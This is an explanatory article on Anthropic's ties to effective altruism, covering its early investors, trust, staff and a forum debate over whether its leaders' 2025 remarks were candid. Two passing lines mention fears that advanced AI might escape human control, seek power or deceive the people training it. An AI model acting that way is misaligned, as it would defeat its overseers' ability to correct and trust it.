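# Anthropic's 2025 statements on effective altruism and the charge of revisionism

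## What did Anthropic's leaders say about effective altruism?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude AI models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in 2021, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Several former employees told the Fortune reporter Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not get on. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day.

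Effective altruism, or EA, is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of its main organisations, describes it as combining compassion with evidence "to find the most effective ways to help others". Shultz (2026), who deplores the movement's influence, quotes that definition in fairness to its members in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. Much of the movement's early work was charity for the world's poorest. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007, compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Its work with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna led to a much larger grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna have given away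 more than $4 billion since 2011.

Effective altruism (EA) began with causes such as malaria nets. Its members look for very large problems that few people work on and that extra money or effort could help to solve. Some of them became convinced that AI systems more capable than people might slip out of human control and kill or disempower everyone. If they are right, lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average, not counting the generations who would otherwise never be born. For years, hardly anybody was working on the problem. Many people reject this reasoning, usually because they think the probabilities are guesswork. But those it persuaded tended to go into AI safety, and Anthropic, which was founded over concerns about AI safety, hired some of them. Nolan writes that most of Anthropic's early employees came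 from the AI safety community and that many also came from EA.

In 2025, Anthropic's president surprised people who knew the company's history by telling a journalist that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism." Critics accused Anthropic's leaders of revisionism, meaning that they had misrepresented the company's past and present connection to the movement. The dispute mixes up three questions: whether Anthropic's leaders call themselves effective altruists, whether the company has strong ties to the EA community, and whether its leaders have been candid about those ties. A person can truthfully reject the label while running a company where many employees accept it.

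### Before the label was a problem

When Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder, in 2017, the couple wrote on their wedding website, "We are both excited about effective altruism", and explained the idea in terms close to the standard definition. They were writing privately to friends, four years before Anthropic existed, and being excited about a set of ideas is a little different from calling oneself an effective altruist. Still, the website makes it hard to believe that she was ever unfamiliar with the subject.

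Daniela also brought it up as a company executive. In early 2022 both siblings appeared on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Daniela recalled that her brother had been "a very early GiveWell fan", from around 2007 or 2008, as she spoke fondly of how the two of them had wanted to make the world better since they were very small. Dario had also signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities, in the movement's early years.

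In November 2022, eight months after that podcast, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran it, was among EA's biggest donors. He had explained his career in the movement's terms, as making as much money as possible in order to give it away. Billions of dollars of customers' deposits had gone to cover his trading firm's spending and bets. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Many people first heard of effective altruism through the scandal. It was also awkward for Anthropic because Bankman-Fried had been one of its early investors.

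Effective altruism's reputation suffered further in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who had voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had held posts in EA organisations, and a doubtful story spread in Silicon Valley that the movement had tried to seize or wreck OpenAI. The board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, and the other two votes came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, neither of whom had been considered an effective altruist. Even if it was false, the story was damaging for anyone selling AI to large companies.

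After that, an AI executive who accepted the label could expect questions about a fraud and a boardroom plot. Dario Amodei already had a similar image problem. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some in Silicon Valley admire him as a visionary, while others dismiss him as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI down and shape it to his own liking. The Amodeis therefore had a reason to say as little as possible about EA, though this doesn't show that what they later said was untrue.

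Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help work out its safety strategy. The company did not announce the hire, but he updated his LinkedIn profile, and in February a spokesperson confirmed to Fortune (2025) that he had become a member of the "technical staff". Fortune itself described him as "closely associated with Effective Altruism".

### The Wired profile

Six weeks later, on 28 March 2025, Wired published a long profile of Anthropic by Steven Levy. Little of it is about EA, and the two quotations that drew criticism total 44 words.

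After discussing the early investors who had links to effective altruism, Levy quoted Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, on the movement. She made three separate claims.

Daniela Amodei began by saying, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." Taken literally, this is hard to fault, since her husband knows more about it than she does. But few readers would take it literally. To someone who had never heard of her, it would suggest a businesswoman whom a reporter had asked about a subject outside her field, and the wedding website alone shows that this is wrong.

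Daniela Amodei also said, "I don't identify with that terminology." Nobody else is in a position to correct her about how she identifies, and there was nothing improper in her saying so, since people leave movements or never quite join them. But "terminology" is an odd word to use, because it rejects only the name. She did not say whether she still held the beliefs associated with effective altruism, or whether they had influenced how she and her brother set up the company.

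Her last sentence was "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term." The claim is heavily hedged, but outsiders can check it. She had a point if she meant that the phrase had gone out of fashion. After FTX, many people who kept the ideas dropped the name, and the EA of 2025 differed from the circle of GiveWell donors her brother had joined in his twenties. But she was wrong if she meant that the movement itself was over, because the Centre for Effective Altruism still operated under that name in March 2025, and its chief executive was one of Anthropic's trustees.

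Levy qualified her answer in his next sentence, which begins with "Yet." He pointed out that her husband had co-founded one of EA's most conspicuous philanthropic ventures, was outspoken about AI safety and had just joined Anthropic. He added that many others also remained engaged with the movement.

Levy then quoted Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early and helps shape how Claude behaves. She said she had "definitely" met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything". Levy noted in brackets that her former husband, William MacAskill, is one of the movement's originators. Askell was describing the company, not her own views or whether she had ever been an effective altruist, so her claim is easier to test than one about what Daniela Amodei identifies with. She may well have been right if "theme" means an official purpose, such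 as one set out in the mission statement or staff handbook, but her claim is much weaker if it means something that keeps turning up among the people and the money. Askell later defended the remark.

Levy did not print his questions, which makes it harder to show that the quotations are lies. He introduces Daniela Amodei's answer only with "Ask Daniela about it" and gives no prompt at all for Askell's. If he asked Amodei whether she was an effective altruist, "I don't identify with that terminology" is a direct answer, if a stiff one. If he asked how far the movement had shaped Anthropic, the same words are a dodge, because she replied about herself rather than the company. The article doesn't show which question he asked, or what either woman said just before and after the sentences he chose.

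A reader of the whole Wired passage learned about the investors, the husband and the ex-husband, and so was unlikely to be fooled. But Levy, the journalist, supplied all of the passage's information about Anthropic's ties to EA, apart from Askell's remark that she had met some effective altruists at work.

### A softer answer

Daniela Amodei put it differently in a later magazine profile, which appears to be TIME's from 2026. The profile was blunter than Levy had been, stating that Anthropic has "deep roots in effective altruism." It again described the family connections, along with the siblings' early donations to GiveWell and the pledge by all seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth. It also said the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the label. That is accurate if it refers only to the label, though the wedding website comes close to embracing it.

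She replied with a comparison to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" but "don't have a political affiliation", and said that was more how she would think about it.

Here she accepted some overlap between herself and EA, which she had not done in Wired. She also did not repeat the two lines that had aged worst, that she was not the expert and that the term was outdated. She shares a good deal with effective altruists but does not consider herself one, and the later quotation conveys this more fairly than the one in Wired.

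In both interviews, she refuses the label and answers by talking about her personal beliefs. Those answers don't cover who provided the company's early money, who its trustees are or where it found its staff, which is mostly what the magazine's writers had been listing. Someone can share half a party's platform without belonging to it, but if the party's donors also funded her business and its officials helped oversee it, most people would want to know that too.

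Another weakness in the comparison is that EA, unlike a political party, has no membership roll to settle who belongs. People show that they are part of it by signing a pledge, going to the conferences, working for one of its organisations or saying that they are effective altruists, and someone may do several of these things without ever using the label. "Affiliation" therefore depends largely on what a person calls herself, which was never the critics' main interest.

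The older answer was still being quoted after the softer one appeared. In September 2026, Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* reported on a memo circulating in the White House that cast Dario Amodei as one of the people who built the EA network. For Anthropic's side, the article said the company "has been working to distance itself from effective altruism", and as evidence it quoted two phrases Wired had published eighteen months earlier, "I don't identify with that terminology" and "not a theme of the organization". It did not mention the political comparison. It added, with a link to Vanity Fair, that Dario Amodei had also insisted in press interviews that he is not a member, a denial that, like his sister's, is about himself.

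By the time of the stock market debut that November, the company was describing what set it apart without mentioning effective altruism. "Some might say weird," Daniela Amodei joked about Anthropic from the stage at the Nasdaq, and she attributed the difference largely to its "safety-first" culture. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies would compete to be the most careful, and that it remained true to its vision. Nolan was writing about effective altruists inside the company and a falling-out with the safety movement that had helped create it, but the spokesperson's statement doesn't mention either subject.

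## How closely was Anthropic tied to the movement?

After the Wired profile came out, critics within effective altruism published a list of Anthropic's connections to the movement, ranging from the company's first investors to the wording of its values. The connections vary greatly in importance, and some have since ended.

### The early money

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, when it was a research group with no product. It named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. The other investors included Moskovitz, the largest donor to EA causes; the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation with roots in the movement; and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt had no particular connection to EA, but the round's leading investors worried about AI for the same reasons as effective altruists.

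Tallinn had funded research on AI risk for about a decade, and he had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, on whose podcast the Amodeis later appeared. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that he had invested in AI companies to have some influence over safety from the inside. By then he doubted that this had worked. He liked Anthropic's focus on safety, but he also thought that another company building powerful AI meant the technology was spreading. Tallinn backed Anthropic out of the same worry about catastrophe that had brought many effective altruists into AI, so his investment is better evidence of a tie than his name on a list would be.

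The second round, which closed in April 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. Anthropic said that Bankman-Fried had led it. Two of his closest colleagues also took part: Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX invested about $500 million for roughly 8% of the company, which then had around 40 employees.

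The FTX investment is the most embarrassing tie on the list and the one that has most clearly ended. When FTX collapsed, its stake in Anthropic passed to its bankruptcy estate, which sold the shares to other investors during 2024 for about $1.3 billion and used the money to help repay creditors. Bankman-Fried never had much say over the company either. Dario Amodei has said he saw enough warning signs to give him only non-voting shares and keep him off the board.

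Moskovitz's investment has lasted longer. He moved a large part of his holding into a nonprofit vehicle, and much of the gain should therefore go to philanthropy.

The first two rounds raised $704 million, about 0.5% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by October 2026. The larger figure comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's stock market filing. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, and Google had invested about $23 billion before it bought another $10 billion of shares alongside the stock market debut. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts their stakes at 14.6% and 13.4%, all in non-voting shares.

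Dividing one sum by the other understates the early investors' importance, though. FTX got about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, while Amazon has paid 36 times as much for less than twice the share. Early money also determines whether there will be a company at all. By the spring of 2022 Anthropic had held two big funding rounds, each led by a major funder of EA or AI safety. If those funders had stayed away, Schmidt or somebody like him might have filled the gap, since the founders were well-known researchers and investors were already interested in AI. But the money they started with came largely from people in or near the movement.

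By late 2026, Anthropic no longer needed money from EA donors, but several of those donors, and many employees who share their views, had become much richer because of Anthropic.

### The trustees

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's founders worried that investors might use this power to put profit ahead of safety, so in 2023, when the company closed its third major funding round, it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust and gave it a special class of stock, Class T. The stock pays nothing but lets the Trust elect some of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company.

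The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust's original design. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. They would also receive advance notice of certain decisions that could materially change the business. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trustees elect four.

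Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. The first members are therefore unusually important, because they and their successors could in principle keep appointing friends for decades.

The first five trustees came from a fairly small circle. Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a catastrophic-risk research centre close to EA. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had shared a house with Dario Amodei and Karnofsky. Both men left within a year, and neither had been replaced when Wired published its profile. The remaining trustees were Zach Robinson, Neil Buddy Shah and Kanika Bahl.

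Robinson had very close ties to the movement. He was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences, and had earlier been chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a large global health organisation that is not part of EA, but he had been a managing director of GiveWell and had spoken at several EA conferences. Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that provides deworming pills and safe water. GiveWell had funded it for years, which shows that GiveWell thought well of the charity's results but is weak evidence about whether Bahl considered herself an effective altruist.

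Even with Bahl counted as a weak case, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. Thousands of people have the standing to oversee an AI company, yet in March 2025 all three people overseeing Anthropic had worked for, run or taken grants from organisations at the centre of EA. Of the ties the critics listed, this was the strongest that still held on the day the profile appeared.

The membership of Anthropic's trust soon changed. Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank, became a trustee in June 2025. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, when Anthropic (2026) repeated that trustees hold no equity in the company. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard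 astrophysicist, took a fourth seat in October, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026), and the fifth seat was empty.

By then Robinson and Bahl had left, and Shah, who chairs the Trust, was the only one of the three remaining. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, still mentions GiveWell when introducing him. One trustee in four with a past job at GiveWell is a real connection, but a much weaker one than three out of three. Mowshowitz, who wants the trustees to focus on the dangers of AI, complains that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

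### What the trustees could do

The critics' case needs some qualification, because a seat on the Trust is a strong tie only if the Trust has real influence over Anthropic. They had written that the Trust could exercise significant control over the company "in theory".

One test of Anthropic's ties to the movement is whom the trustees chose as directors, and they chose the sort of people who sit on the boards of large companies. In May 2024, when Robinson, Shah and Bahl were the only trustees, the Trust made its first appointment, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent. A year later the same three picked Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Later appointments included Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom Anthropic praised for his experience in a heavily regulated industry.

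The board lost its clearest link to EA in the month Kreps arrived. Luke Muehlhauser left the board that month to concentrate on his job at Open Philanthropy, where he worked on AI governance grants. The critics' list did not include him, although directors vote on the company's business and trustees do not. An employee of EA's biggest funder therefore helped oversee Anthropic directly in its first years, but he had been off the board for ten months by the time of the Wired interview.

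The trustees' majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), works out who had elected each director as of early October 2026. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, but had been slow to fill a fourth seat, empty since Kreps resigned in May. The trustees had thereby given up their majority, since their choices held only three of the six occupied seats. If the board had split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote.

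*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that the company had not published the details. A writer called loops found nothing in Anthropic's corporate charter that would let stockholders do this without the trustees' consent, and inferred that any such rule must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Anthropic published the trust and founder agreements on 26 October 2026, among the 33 exhibits to its filing that Rijo reviewed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and the employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust.

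The stock market debut added a second centre of power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public, confirms that the trustees elect and can remove a majority of the directors. But it also describes a single "Class F" share, owned by a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

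The Trust's stock has no such expiry date, so its importance should grow as founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over the board quickly. For now the founders matter more, so they and the people they hire are better evidence of EA's influence on Anthropic than the trustees are.

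### The founders and the staff

Dario Amodei's early involvement went well beyond liking GiveWell. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, which roughly 10,000 people have now taken, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and he and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions about AI while they both lived with Karnofsky.

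Signing the pledge that early means more than signing it now, because in the first years there was no large public movement to join and people mostly heard of the pledge through friends or a few blogs. The pledge is also meant to last until the signer retires, so it doesn't lapse the way a job does. Still, someone can keep giving away a tenth of their income without having much else to do with EA, and the house and the advisory work date from before Anthropic. These ties show Dario Amodei's background but can't establish what he believes in 2026.

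Karnofsky's arrival in January 2025 is better evidence of Anthropic's current ties to the movement. He had led both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, so few people had done more to decide where the movement's money went. Some of his closeness to Anthropic comes through his wife, but he took on safety work there that he had already been doing for years at Open Philanthropy.

Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025, eight months after the Wired profile. Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent years at Open Philanthropy studying whether advanced AI might seek power or deceive the people training it. He joined Anthropic to help work out what character and values Claude should have. In an essay about the decision, he wrote that companies like Anthropic were building technology with a substantial chance of destroying humanity's future, and that he had hesitated to work for one. People were evidently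 still moving from EA organisations to Anthropic, including some with serious doubts about the company.

Two well-known hires are weak evidence about the rest of the staff, and nobody has published a count of how many Anthropic employees identify with effective altruism. The evidence consists of remarks by staff and recollections, like those behind Nolan's statement that many early employees came from the movement. One employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote in 2025 that many colleagues did too, and that Anthropic had far more of EA's flavour than almost any other large company but far less than an EA organisation.

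That sounds plausible, and the share of effective altruists on staff has probably fallen. When Anthropic had 40 employees, a dozen effective altruists would have been nearly a third of the company and sat in most of its important meetings. A company of thousands could employ several hundred and still have many teams without one. But those who joined early are more likely to be senior and to own a lot of stock, so a headcount would miss some of their influence.

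The critics also pointed to Anthropic's work on "model welfare", the question of whether AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, for which it had hired a dedicated researcher. Effective altruists took up this question before most people did, and that probably influenced Anthropic's interest, but philosophers and scientists outside EA also study machine consciousness. The critics' weakest evidence is the company's stated aim of making decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". An effective altruist could have written that, but so could nearly any technology company. OpenAI, for example, has long said that it wants AI to benefit all of humanity.

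### The promise to give most of it away

The stock market debut gave the co-founders' 80% pledge a dollar value. Each of the seven owned about 240 million shares at the time of the filing, according to Lichtenberg. At the offering price of $83, each stake is worth about $20 billion, and the pledge covers about $16 billion of that. The seven pledges total around $112 billion, about 28 times what Moskovitz and Tuna have given away since 2011. This wealth is only on paper and its value will change with the share price, but no group of people with links to EA has ever promised anything close to that amount.

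People outside effective altruism also promise fortunes to charity. Since 2010, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett have been asking billionaires to give away at least half of their wealth, and most of those who agreed have no connection to the movement. The founders' pledge is a strong tie to EA only if the money goes to causes and organisations that the movement favours, and the percentage pledged doesn't show where the money will go.

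The founders will not have to give up control to keep their promise. The Class F share lets each of them keep a say in the controlling vote even after parting with 98% of their stock. Rijo also found, among the exhibits, irrevocable agreements by two charities that let Dario Amodei vote their Anthropic shares.

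## Were the statements misleading?

The fullest case against Anthropic's leaders appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, two days after the Wired profile. In *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, the pseudonymous user burner2 (2025), who also compiled the list of ties, argued that it was "dishonest to suggest there aren't strong ties between Anthropic and the EA community". burner2 did not object to the Amodeis declining the label, or want Anthropic to call itself an EA organisation, but thought the leaders could simply have said, when asked, that EA principles motivate many people at the company.

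burner2 guessed that Anthropic had decided to keep its distance from a name with bad associations, and thought this unwise, since anybody could look up the ties. There was also a worry about the future. Many people regarded Anthropic as the most responsible of the leading AI companies, and burner2 now had less trust in its leaders to be honest when more was at stake.

Forum users gave the post a score of 319, about three times that of the most popular reply. Most of the voters were probably effective altruists, who had some reason to feel snubbed, so the score is poor evidence of how other people saw the quotations.

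### The founder who is no longer Catholic

Lorenzo Buonanno, who defended the two women at greatest length, thought the critics were confusing membership of a social community with wanting to do good. He believed the Amodeis when they said they didn't belong to the community, and they had never denied wanting to do good.

Buonanno asked readers to imagine a Catholic who starts a company to do good, raises money from some Catholic investors and hires some Catholics. Ten years later, the founder has left the Church. Buonanno saw nothing dishonest in the founder saying that they don't identify with the term "Catholic" and that the company isn't Catholic, although some employees are. The founder's gifts to charity wouldn't prove a secret faith either. For the same reason, he gave little weight to the pledges that Dario Amodei and Askell had signed more than ten years earlier. The 46th signer,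 three places after Amodei, had since said that the movement got too stupid for him.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Amodeis are secretly effective altruists, but burner2 hadn't claimed that. The story also leaves out the awkward parts of Anthropic's position. Suppose the founder's husband had set up two of the Church's best-known charities and just joined the company, and one of its three trustees was a bishop. "This is not a Catholic company" might still be true, but a customer who heard only that and later learned about the husband and the bishop would probably feel that the founder had kept something back.

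burner2's reply to Buonanno relied on the difference between a false statement and a misleading one. A false statement is untrue as it stands. A misleading statement may be true, but it leads the listener to believe something that isn't. A driver who tells a police officer "I had a glass of wine with dinner" is telling the truth if he drank one glass with dinner, and misleading the officer if he drank four more afterwards. burner2 thought that Askell's remark worked in a similar way. Someone who knew nothing about Anthropic might picture a company like Google, where one occasionally meets an effective altruist in the cafeteria.

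Buonanno answered that nobody would picture this after reading the whole passage, which mentions the early investors' links to EA just before the quotations. burner2 pointed out that Levy had written that part. A misleading remark does little harm when a journalist immediately corrects it, but the speaker can't take credit for the correction.

Lukas Gloor objected mainly to how the leaders had treated the past. He wrote that people can change what they identify as, but that these were "clumsy" attempts to play down an old association, and that he would have been just as annoyed if EA had not been involved. He thought they could have admitted that Anthropic's history and EA's were intertwined and still criticised what the movement had become, for instance for a streak of purism. Another commenter, Mjreard, argued that people who have left the movement should at least acknowledge that they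 were once in it. Buonanno's founder could do that by adding "any more" to the denial. Wired quoted no such acknowledgement from Daniela Amodei, though she may never have thought of herself as an effective altruist.

### The wedding website

Nick Laing was blunter than burner2. He accepted that Amodei didn't identify with the term, but he found it hard to see "I'm not the expert on effective altruism" as "anything other than a lie". He wrote that she would probably destroy him in a quiz on the subject, and that she was married to Karnofsky. A commenter called Buck replied that nobody should assume someone is an expert on something because their spouse is.

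But Laing had better evidence than the marriage. He quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, which he thought Amodei herself had written. The couple said they were excited about effective altruism and asked guests to donate to charities recommended by GiveWell instead of giving presents.

Several people disliked the comparison between someone's wedding page and their corporate PR. David Mathers agreed with everything Laing said but warned that ordinary people would find it "a bit weird and obsessive and mean." Ben West, who had recruited for leadership jobs in EA, said that people in every circle he had belonged to would consider it a low blow. He added that a fair number of the people he had wanted to hire had turned him down for reasons like not wanting the forum to scrutinize their personal lives.

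A commenter named Rebecca replied that people were criticising what Amodei had chosen to tell a journalist, and using the website to check it, rather than criticising her personal life. Another commenter, Jason, thought a wedding website was much less private than a conversation between partners, since hundreds of people may read it and nobody has promised to keep it secret. He also argued that the more power a person has over others, the stronger the public's claim to know such things, and that an AI executive's view of EA is a matter of real public interest.

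Rebecca and Jason have the stronger argument. West's point about recruitment is a good general reason to leave people's private lives alone, but Laing had quoted a few lines about a public movement and where to send money, none of them intimate. The lines show that Amodei knew about the movement, but they are weak evidence about whether she identified with it eight years later, because people can lose enthusiasm.

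Laing also found it absurd for Daniela Amodei to call the term outdated when her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had set up two of the movement's biggest institutions and both were still thriving. The family tie, at least, is easy to disclose. METR's short biography *Holden Karnofsky* discloses in one sentence that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Karnofsky once advised it without pay.

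### What Askell said next

Commenters in the thread were easier on Askell, partly because she had been so open about herself. Mathers noted that she had written her doctoral thesis on infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes with infinite amounts of good or harm), which he considered an EA topic. She had then moved into AI in 2018, when few philosophers did, and her personal website still prominently displayed her Giving What We Can membership. He didn't think she was being dishonest or trying to distance herself from the movement. She had said only that Anthropic wasn't an EA organisation.

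She answered her critics on X in January 2026, and Gloor copied her reply into the thread. She wrote that the reaction had made her realise that many people in EA have a "very poor understanding of how media works". She said that her statement "was (and is) true", that it had been part of a much longer and better explanation, and that she had no control over how much of that explanation Wired printed.

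This is believable. Reporters often use only a sentence or two from a long interview, and seldom the most careful ones. But nobody can judge the longer explanation without seeing it, and she didn't repeat it in the passage Gloor copied. Repeating it would have helped her more than complaining about her critics.

Her colleague RavenclawPrefect, the Anthropic employee who described the company as having much of EA's flavour, had already taken a middle position. RavenclawPrefect thought the quoted statements gave "a pretty misleading picture of Anthropic when taken in isolation" and would not have made them, but also thought that many of the comments were uncharitable and that almost anyone would look bad after a journalist had searched their statements for the most damning ones. Employees usually have reasons to defend their company, so the admission that the picture was misleading deserves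 more weight than the sympathy for the people quoted. RavenclawPrefect claimed no special knowledge of what the founders believed.

### Which of the remarks were false?

Probably none of the statements is misleading if taken literally. As printed, "I'm not the expert" is the most misleading of Daniela Amodei's three claims. The full interview could show that it wasn't misleading, since "the expert" may well have referred to her husband, Karnofsky. If she had just told Levy that Karnofsky was the person to ask, then the remark acknowledged the connection and Wired cut the part that made this clear.

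There is no evidence that "I don't identify with that terminology" was untrue. Whether it misled anyone depends on the question it answered, which Levy left out. A commenter called Yarrow doubted that Levy had asked whether Anthropic was an effective altruist company.

Her claim that the term was outdated comes closest to being false, and Laing treated it as a smear. Buonanno read it more kindly, arguing that EA was a very different idea and community when Dario Amodei signed his pledge, so the word might well seem dated to someone who remembered those years. A commenter called quinn suspected some snobbery, suggesting she might think that the real EA was an older thing that had died and that the people on the forum in 2025 were lame. On either reading, she was giving an opinion about a word, which she introduced as "my impression", so it's hard to call the claim a lie.

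Askell said she had "definitely" met effective altruists at Anthropic. This was true but a considerable understatement, if RavenclawPrefect was right that many employees identified with the movement. Her other claim, that EA was "not a theme of the organization", can't be settled without the missing explanation. She might have gone on to say that many of her colleagues were effective altruists but the company didn't select for it or talk about it much, which few people would have objected to.

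So burner2 was right that the quotations, as Wired printed them, made the ties sound weaker than they were. "Dishonest" is a stronger charge, because it requires that the speakers meant to leave that impression. They had a motive, but that is weak evidence of intent when Wired chose which sentences to print.

### One odd remark

Yarrow complained that the post's title suggested a pattern that the post did not show. People misspeak in interviews, and several similar statements from Amodei would have looked much more like dishonesty. Karthik Tadepalli replied that the title was a joke echoing the OpenAI board's complaint that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Yarrow had forgotten the phrase, but answered that the post itself made the same charge without joking. Yarrow had been "so excited to be mad" but was disappointed, and thought burner2 was jumping to conclusions by inferring a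 communications decision from a few ambiguous words.

Dylan Richardson also saw only "a single slightly odd sentence". Richardson thought a company had good reason to be skittish about EA, because a firm that happens to be full of Mormons is very different from one that calls itself a Mormon company. Yarrow asked whether this amounted to letting leaders say what sounds good instead of what is true. Richardson said it did not, and that leaders should deflect, as chief executives do all the time. But even Richardson, who was defending Amodei, thought her answer in Wired would ideally have made her own relationship with EA clear before she moved on.

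Yarrow was right on the evidence available in April 2025. In a later TIME profile, Amodei compared herself to someone who shares part of a political ideology without being affiliated. On the forum, anormative called this "a notable change" in *anormative's quick takes* and took her to mean that Anthropic's leaders were "lowercase" effective altruists, who share the ideas but don't identify with the community or its organisations. Someone else replied that her position hadn't changed and that this was reputation management after FTX. A third person suspected that people had laughed at the Wired answer so much that she could no longer stick to it, but thought the new answer was more accurate.

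These readings are compatible, since embarrassment sometimes makes people more accurate. The new answer is evidence against Anthropic having a settled policy of denying any connection. It also makes the old answer harder to excuse, because it shows she could acknowledge some common ground in a sentence without calling herself an effective altruist.

### Giving credit

The most popular reply to burner2, from West, was more about fairness than honesty. He said he sympathised with people who don't want to tell a hostile journalist what they identify as. But he saw the EA community as a shared resource that supplies organisations with money and staff. He argued that too few people will support it in future if the organisations that draw on it never mention how useful it was. He hoped Anthropic's leaders would explain what they did and didn't get out of EA, perhaps in the comments. None did so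 there under their own names.

Buonanno thought Anthropic had already given a lot back. Its early investors had made large gains on paper, its founders had pledged most of their equity, and it published research on AI safety and model welfare. He also didn't see why hiring people should count as taking something from the movement, especially if they believed no other job would let them do more good. West agreed that he had overstated his case and edited his comment, but he kept his main point, that people undersupply things like this partly because they don't hear how much companies such as Anthropic gain from them.

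West's narrower version still holds despite Buonanno's objection, because future donors wouldn't learn from even a very large donation that a community of a few thousand people helped to start one of the world's most valuable companies. RavenclawPrefect agreed that Anthropic should say more about the value it had received, but noted that much of the strongest opposition to the company also came from people associated with EA. A company might reasonably hesitate to promote a movement when some of its members want to shut the company down.

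Marcus Abramovitch made a similar argument about the movement's name. He argued that people who avoid the label after a scandal protect their own reputations, but the movement loses people whom others would have been glad to be associated with, and the name gets worse for everyone who keeps it. "I'm a proud EA," he wrote. In *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, Nanda, a well-known AI safety researcher, also announced that he still identified as an effective altruist and not as "EA adjacent", the phrase for people who share the ideas but avoid the name. He condemned the fraud at FTX and said it had nothing to do with whether he endorsed the philosophy. Someone replied that other high-status people should say the same, "if they think it isn't an outdated term".

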